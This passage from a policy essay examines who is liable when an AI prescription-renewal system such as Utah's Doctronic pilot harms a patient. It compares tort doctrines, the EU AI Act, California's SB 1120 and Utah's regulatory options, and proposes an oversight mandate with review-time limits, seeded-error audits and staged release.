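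Negligent supervision is the claim that carries over most easily to AI, because the duty to supervise belongs to a person. But if the plan requires a physician to review a 5% sample, and the injured patient's file isn't in it, she has done what the plan required. The patient would have to show that the plan itself was unreasonable, which suggests that whoever designed it may be liable.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) proposes a way to assign liability when there is no wrongdoer. It argues that the law should judge AI by objective standards of behavior and hold the people and companies that design and use it to those standards. A company shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. In the refill case, a court could ask whether a reasonable clinician would have renewed the drug without a kidney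 result. If not, the person or company that deployed the AI would be liable, as an employer would be for a careless employee.

The difficulty is that AI and people make different mistakes. A system might harm a third as many patients as physicians do, but mostly through mistakes no physician would make. Its owner would pay for nearly every injury, which seems acceptable because there would be far fewer injuries.

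Patients can also sue the developer for a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with a chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability and negligence claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. A California law in force since January 1, 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or blame someone else.

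Courts have said very little about prescribing AI. Mello told Marketplace in June that courts hadn't worked out whether the company behind the AI has a prescribing doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

### Clinician, hospital or developer

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. She should be able to give reasons for following or rejecting the AI's advice, even when nobody can trace how the system reached its answer. Approving an output without applying her own judgment would violate her professional duties.

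Medical boards can discipline physicians but can't regulate software, which helps explain this position. FSMB partly recognizes the gap. It wants boards to be able to audit AI tools, and to examine whether the legal definition of practicing medicine covers providers that are "human or otherwise".

Bressman and colleagues assign liability differently in their licensing proposal. According to Penn LDI's summary, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the AI has a restricted license or performs higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as the AI gains autonomy, for instance in lower-risk functions.

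The two positions conflict most when the AI does nearly everything. FSMB wants scrutiny of the physician to increase as a tool comes closer to practicing medicine, while Bressman and colleagues would move liability away from her. The Bressman rule makes more sense for damages, because a physician can't prevent errors in decisions she never sees, but FSMB's makes more sense for the decision to use the tool.

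Bressman and colleagues' rule has a weakness. If having a supervising clinician keeps the developer from being liable, the developer has a reason to retain one who signs off on everything and little reason to seek the unrestricted license. Sharing liability between the developer and the clinician from the start would avoid this.

States have begun to divide responsibility by law, but inconsistently. Illinois makes therapists fully responsible for the AI's output, while Rhode Island doesn't. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates. Doctronic's terms cite that law and add that its physicians keep "ultimate clinical responsibility" whether or not they review the output.

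The hospital or clinic deserves more attention than these proposals give it, because it chooses the AI system, decides how many cases each physician reviews, and often controls whether the physician can see the lab results. The developer is better placed to fix a fault that affects every clinic, but it can't give physicians more time to review each chart.

### What Utah's terms provide

Utah's contract with Doctronic makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system. The contract preserves all of an injured patient's legal remedies against the company and requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the state agencies involved. Legion Health's agreement doesn't waive patients' remedies either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

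The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies must insure against AI-related malpractice or set aside their own funds, though Doctronic's original contract contains no such requirement. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering its AI. In IT Brief UK, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said of patients' problems, "Whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk."

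Doctronic's earlier terms of service limited its liability much more. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a statement in them that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to a cap on damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Under that cap, Doctronic could have argued that it owed the man with brain damage only $200.

Doctronic's *Terms of Service* have since changed. For Utah renewals, the cap is now the limit of the applicable insurance, and the general disclaimers for Doctronic's AI don't apply. Patients must take most disputes to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days, and they can't join a class action. The cap gives no dollar figure and covers the company's aggregate liability. If one software fault injured 50 people and the insurance limit were $3 million, they might have to share it, at $60,000 each.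 (Courts may refuse to enforce such a cap on malpractice claims.)

Every renewal carries a physician's name, and under the terms it counts as that physician's practice of medicine "whether or not that physician reviews" it. This probably settles the question that Dr. Stover contested in Ohio, since the terms recognize the physician's relationship with a patient he or she may never have heard of. That will matter more once Doctronic leaves full review. To do so, it now needs 250 filled prescriptions in each drug group and the state's approval.

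But the state has also promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she relies on the AI and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. This changes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians, at least under the contract, although the office's FAQ says they are "untouched". A named prescriber can still face a malpractice claim over a renewal for which the licensing division has agreed not to discipline her.

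### One refill under each rule

Here is how the man's case might come out if a physician approved the renewal, and if nobody looked at it:

| Rule | A physician approved it | No physician looked |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Her employer pays if she was negligent | No negligent employee, unless a court treats the AI as one |
| Borrowed servant | Whoever had the right to control her review pays for her negligence | No worker to borrow |
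| Captain of the ship | Probably nobody, since she wasn't in charge of an operating room | Nobody |
| Negligent supervision | She pays if careful review would probably have prevented the harm | The physician or company pays if it was unreasonable to skip review |
| Product liability | The developer pays if the product was defective, but may blame her | The developer pays if the product was defective |
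| FSMB | She answers to her board | The physician who chose to use the AI answers to her board |
| Bressman and colleagues | She and her institution pay | The developer pays, if the AI's license allows it to act alone |
| Ayres and Balkin | Those who designed or deployed the AI pay if a reasonable clinician would have refused | Same |
| Utah's terms | He can sue the physician and company; insurance limits cap what the company owes | Same, and the named physician faces no discipline merely for being named |

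The patient has a weak claim against a physician who saw only what the AI collected, because reading it carefully wouldn't have revealed his kidney result. She might still be negligent for not asking for a kidney test. His best claim is probably against the company, for renewing lisinopril without a recent test. The state's memo had warned that the prescription records Doctronic checks may lack such results, so the company would have difficulty arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the risk.

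### The moral crumple zone

The physician could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its maker.

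A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers inadequately and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Vasquez could have prevented the death, so she wasn't blamed for something entirely outside her control. But Uber had far more control over the risk, and it settled with the family and faced no criminal penalty.

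A physician who has 14 seconds per prescription can't read the patient's file in that time, and she didn't choose the AI or the staffing. If her signature makes her liable for every error, the company is in effect paying her to be sued in its place.

Liability can depend on how much control each party had. In negligence cases, courts already consider what a reasonable person could have done with the time and information available. If the kidney result was on the physician's screen and she ignored it, she should be liable. If the clinic gave her only 14 seconds to review the file, the clinic should be liable. If the developer didn't design the system to request the result, the developer is at fault. A physician who takes $5 a signature for files she knows she can't read also has some control, because she can turn the job down.

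Elish's charge is therefore strongest against rules that hold a physician responsible simply because of her position, as the Illinois law and FSMB's policy largely do. It is weaker against negligence law, if courts can find out who controlled what. To do that, they need records of what the reviewer could see, how much time she had, and what happened to colleagues who refused to sign. The company usually holds those records, and an injured patient may have to sue to get them.

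The liability of Utah's named prescribers should depend on who controls the protocol. If the physician wrote the rules under which the AI renews lisinopril, or could change them, it is fair to hold her responsible for leaving out the kidney test. If the company wrote them and only needed her license number, it should bear most of the liability.

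## What a law requiring AI oversight would have to specify

A court can judge a reviewer more fairly if the law has already specified what she must check, which records she gets and how many cases she may take on. Existing oversight mandates leave much of this undefined. Two of the more detailed mandates are the European Union's AI Act, which covers many kinds of high-risk AI, and a California law on health insurers.

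### The EU AI Act

The main oversight rules in the EU AI Act are *Article 14*, which applies to the provider (the company that develops the system), and *Article 26*, which applies to the deployer (the organization that uses it).

The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, report serious incidents immediately and keep logs for at least six months.

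These rules mostly concern what an overseer is able to do. They set neither a minimum share of decisions she must review nor a maximum number she can handle. A deployer could give Dr. C excellent training and a stop button, and she could still approve everything without looking. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources.

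The provider could fill this gap. Article 14 lets it identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so its instructions could cap each reviewer at 20 cases an hour. But that would make its product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

The act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. Requiring separate verification matters because nurses' double checks are seldom independent in practice.

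Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak safeguard, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when an overseer has recognized her own bias or when oversight is "effective".

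The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for a list of uses that includes hiring, credit, education and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Regulated products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the later date would probably apply to an AI prescriber.

Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to describe updates as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The Commission must also issue guidelines on both articles, and these could supply some of the missing numbers.

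### California's SB 1120

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the specific clinical issues may do so. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. When an insurer notifies the doctor of a denial, it must give the name and direct phone number of the person responsible.

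The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can apparently still let software approve care. That makes sense for insurance, where the harm to patients comes from wrong denials. With prescriptions, a wrong approval is usually the greater danger, so a legislature adapting this law for AI prescribing would have to apply the ban to approvals instead.

SB 1120 sets deadlines for decisions, normally five business days and 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum review time. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file, as former Cigna staff described, would clearly break the law. Proving it would be harder, because the insurer doesn't have to record which documents the doctor opened. California's regulator surveys health plans every three years and examines a statistical sample of case files, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *DMHC CADP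 Conference July 2026* (2026), but its examiners might see nothing wrong with a file that contains a signature and a denial letter.

The California Department of Insurance, the state's other insurance regulator, repeats in its guidance *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) that AI may not "supplant" a clinician's decision. The guidance doesn't define "supplant" or limit caseloads. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also passed laws in 2025 on insurers' use of AI, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

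| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's qualifications | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | License, and competence in the clinical issue |
| Information | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | Patient's history and circumstances, doctor's recommendation |
| Time | Not specified | Maximum only |
| Power to stop the system | Yes | She decides each denial but can't stop the software |
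| Caseload | No limit | No limit |
| Audit | Logs, but no test of the overseers | State inspection and periodic review of the software |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to Standard Intelligence | A penalty for each failure; a willful violation by a health plan is a crime |

Both laws therefore deal with scope and review. Neither has a supervision ratio or staged autonomy, and neither settles who compensates an injured patient.

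### Whether people can do the job

Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI. Green (2022), the best-known critic of such rules, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight asked of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm.

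Utah defended the Doctronic pilot mainly by saying that a physician reviewed every prescription renewal. The state's published figures include how often those physicians agreed with the AI but don't include how many errors they caught.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

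Green's claim about people's abilities is too general to apply to medicine without qualification, because performance depends heavily on the task and the conditions. Hospital pharmacists caught 79% of technicians' errors, while the physicians in the skin disease study corrected only about a third of the AI's. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he mentions overseers with tight schedules and many cases, problems a law could fix.

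Dropping the requirement for human review without replacing it could also leave patients worse off. So his argument is strongest as a case for testing oversight before anyone relies on it, which is roughly what he proposes. Public review could become a formality too, since few people will read a study of catch rates.

### What the person is there to do

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a law requiring human oversight has to specify the human's role. That role might be to correct errors, take over when the system fails, answer for the result, slow the process down, or treat the people affected with dignity.

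Each role needs different conditions. A physician responsible for catching bad renewals needs the patient's record and a few minutes per case. One who takes over in emergencies needs to answer the phone quickly but can ignore routine cases. One who is accountable for the result needs insurance and some control over the protocol. Once full review ends, Doctronic's named prescribers will mostly be in this last role, although patients who see a doctor's name will probably assume that the doctor checked the renewal.

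A law covering everything from hiring to border control arguably can't assign one role to every overseer. To get around this, Gaube and colleagues offer a template that each organization fills in for its own system. The template divides oversight into three layers, which are real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. For prescription renewals, a physician who stops a bad prescription would be doing real-time oversight. An engineer who notices that the system keeps missing the same drug interaction, and fixes the problem, would be doing systemic oversight. Whoever enforces the rules would be doing compliance oversight.

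They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring showed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. They didn't test whether organizations that use the template catch more errors. But they define effective oversight by how much it reduces harm, so having a person in place isn't enough to meet their definition.

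### A mandate for prescription renewals

A state that wants to regulate a program like Doctronic's could start with these eight clauses. The numbers in them are first guesses, which the state should revise as data come in.

1. **Permitted tasks.** The system may renew only drugs on a state list, at the same dose. The list sets conditions for each drug. For lisinopril, the system must obtain the patient's latest kidney and potassium results, no more than 12 months old, or refer the patient to a clinician.
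2. **Trained supervisor.** Reviewers must be licensed to prescribe the drug and must have practiced on the system's known errors, with feedback. They see the patient's health record as well as what the system collected. They can refuse any renewal and suspend the system for any drug. The company may not pay them per approval or penalize refusals.
3. **Review time.** A reviewer may decide at most 20 renewals in any hour, counting work for all companies. That allows an average of three minutes each. If no reviewer is free, the renewal waits, and a patient who is about to run out goes to a clinician or pharmacist.
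4. **Staged release.** Reviewers check the first 250 renewals in each drug group before the pharmacy gets them, and the next 1,000 overall within one working day. After that, they check every high-risk renewal in advance, plus a random 5% of the others or 100 a month, whichever is more. A new version must pass test cases that the company has never seen, and reviewers then check its first 250 renewals in advance.
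5. **Catch rate.** An auditor places at least 200 seeded errors a year in the review queue, with no connection to a pharmacy. The auditor publishes the share that reviewers catch and the share of sound renewals that they refuse. From the second year, they must catch at least 70% of the seeded errors.
6. **Independent audit.** The state chooses the auditor, the company pays, and the auditor reports to the state. Other physicians also review a random sample of real cases without seeing the first decision.
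7. **Incident reports.** The company reports any death or hospital admission that a renewal may have caused within 24 hours of learning of it. It then searches its logs for every patient exposed to the same fault and contacts them.
8. **Liability.** The company pays if the system renews a drug that a reasonable clinician would have refused, even if a reviewer approved it. Reviewers are liable only for errors they could have found with the information and time they had. The company's insurance must cover each patient separately.

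### Which clauses have precedents

The clauses on permitted tasks, supervisors and staged release come fairly directly from clinical practice. Physician assistants have lists of the drug categories they may prescribe, and residents earn independence one task at a time. These precedents show that such rules are workable, but there is less evidence of how much harm they prevent. The lisinopril condition would have protected the man with failing kidneys only if the hospital's result had reached the record the system searched.

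Anesthesia provides a precedent for limiting a supervisor's load, and anesthesia patients did slightly worse as that load rose. Nobody has shown that three minutes is the right amount of time for a renewal.

The minimum of 100 random checks a month is meant for small programs. If an update raised the error rate to 2%, a sample of 100 would contain at least one error in 87% of months, compared with 40% for a sample of 25. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have a 70% chance of finding at least one in the sample of 100.

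Re-testing after updates is new to clinical supervision, because a hospital never replaces all its residents at once. Measuring the catch rate is also new, although airports have long tested their screeners this way. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In an experiment by the same researchers, people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

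The 70% threshold lies between the 66% that single nurses caught in a simulation and the 79% that pharmacists caught. Those checks were simpler than reviewing a whole medication history, so 70% may be too high. With 200 tests, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and reviewers whose true rate was 70% would score below the threshold about half the time. The state should penalize a company only when the result is clearly below the threshold, at 126 or fewer of the 200.

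California has a recent precedent for the audit clause, though it didn't involve AI. After the state found that the health insurer Anthem had mishandled patients' grievances, Anthem agreed to a corrective plan running through at least 2029. An outside auditor oversees the plan and reports directly to the regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The state's routine survey, conducted every three years, would be far too infrequent for software that might change every month.

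Hospitals already report incidents, but searching the logs for other affected patients is new. There is almost no evidence on what happens to patients after an AI error. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports and found none that evaluated accountability or redress after such an error.

### Cost and access

The cost of this mandate depends mostly on how many patients share it. Suppose that a review costs $7.50, one renewal in ten is high-risk and the audit costs $100,000 a year:

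| | 500 renewals a month | 50,000 renewals a month |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews a month | 150 | 7,250 |
| Review cost per renewal | $2.25 | $1.09 |
| Audit cost per renewal | $16.67 | $0.17 |
| Total per renewal | About $19 | About $1.25 |

(This leaves out the seeded errors and the extra review after a launch or update.)

The mandate is cheap for a program that handles 50,000 renewals a month, but it could shut down one that handles 500, leaving only large companies. The state could avoid this by paying for the audit during a pilot, or by hiring one auditor for all its pilots.

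Higher prices also harm patients, because some will stop taking their pills. Suppose the mandate prevents 20 errors per 10,000 renewals and one error in 50 does serious harm, so that it prevents 0.4 serious injuries. If one in 500 patients who go without a renewal is seriously harmed, the mandate does more good than harm as long as it causes fewer than 200 patients, or 2%, to go without. These rates are invented, but a state could estimate the real ones during a pilot. If the mandate actually prevented far fewer errors, a lighter one would be safer for patients overall.

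Using more AI in the checking could lower the cost. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that cheap models sort the cases, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and people see only those that remain risky or unresolved. This would spare reviewers many false alarms. But if a kidney result is missing from the record, every model could miss the problem, so the random sample would still be necessary.

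Companies may argue that the mandate holds AI to a higher standard than human clinicians, since nobody plants errors in the charts that physicians review when they supervise PAs. It does, partly because a software fault can reach every patient and partly because testing is easy when the whole process is already on a screen. It might be worth testing physicians who supervise people too.

### Utah's four options

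Utah is still deciding what should replace its temporary agreements. The State of Utah asked its medical board to help evaluate four long-term models, which its slides call "hypotheses" and describe in a line or two each:

| Model | The state's outline | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a physician's collaboration and oversight | A physician can limit what the AI does | Needs enough physicians who really check |
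| Physician-style licensure | The FDA evaluates training, then the state monitors a "digital residency" and enforces the rules | The state can restrict or revoke a license | Unclear what happens when the model changes |
| Clinical trials | Structured, monitored trials provide the evidence | Can show whether patients do better | Says little about later versions |
| Lifecycle management | Oversight of the model throughout its life, including adverse outcomes, bias and drift | Continues after launch | Unclear who must act on a bad result |

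(Drift is a change in a model's performance over time, for instance because its patients have changed.)

Trials would provide the best evidence, because the state could randomly assign patients to the AI or to ordinary renewals and compare their health. But a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hospital admissions from 0.5% to 1%. At 500 new patients a month, recruiting them would take nearly 19 months, and by then the company would probably want to use a newer model.

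Revoking a license is harder for software than for a physician. If a state suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually absorb her patients. If it suspends a system with 100,000 patients, they all need another clinician at once, and the state may hesitate even when it has good reason to act. A licensing law should require the company to have a plan for who would treat its patients after a suspension, and to have it in place before the system serves that many.

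The four models work better in combination. The example mandate is mostly collaborative practice at first, when physicians check everything, and becomes more like lifecycle management as review loosens. A state could add a randomized trial during the early stages and use a license to enforce the rest. Lifecycle management seems the most important in the long run, because a system could satisfy the other three and later get worse.

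### Outside health care

According to Gross (2026), in *Calif. Automation Rules Highlight Insurance AI Challenges*, California's rules on automated decision tools place their heaviest duties on certain businesses that use them for lending, education, employment, pay, health care or housing. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses overlaps heavily with these.

In most of these fields, the overseer has no license to lose. A recruiter who approves an AI's rejections without reading them answers only to her employer, which may be pleased that she works quickly. No licensing board will investigate her, and there is no settled standard for who deserves an interview.

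Limits on tasks and caseload, re-testing after updates, independent audits and incident reports would still work without a licensed profession. A law could also set its own training requirements and protect overseers from being fired for refusing to approve a decision.

The catch rate is harder to transfer because it requires agreement on what counts as an error. An auditor could seed clear mistakes, such as an application that the AI rejected for lacking a degree the applicant has, but not cases in which the AI overlooked someone who would have been good at the job. The people who reject an applicant never find out how well she would have done.

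Discrimination is also a problem because it may be invisible in any single case. If an AI system rejects 60% of qualified women and 40% of equally qualified men, each rejection can look reasonable to the person reviewing it. Under a law that relied on a person approving each rejection, even a careful reviewer would miss the pattern. An auditor could find it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or by comparing thousands of decisions.

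Incident reports would also miss more errors than they do in medicine, because a patient who gets the wrong drug may end up in the hospital, while a wrongly rejected applicant usually applies elsewhere. For many of these systems, the AI Act will require deployers to tell people that they are subject to them, which at least gives those people a reason to complain.

Some fields, such as air traffic control, are much more like medicine. Controllers have licenses and detailed procedures, and an investigation normally follows when two aircraft come too close, so the template should transfer fairly well. It fits a welfare office badly, because someone whose claim an algorithm rejects can't take it to a competing office. There, Green's demand for evidence and public approval before the agency adopts the algorithm would probably do more good than requiring another signature on each decision.
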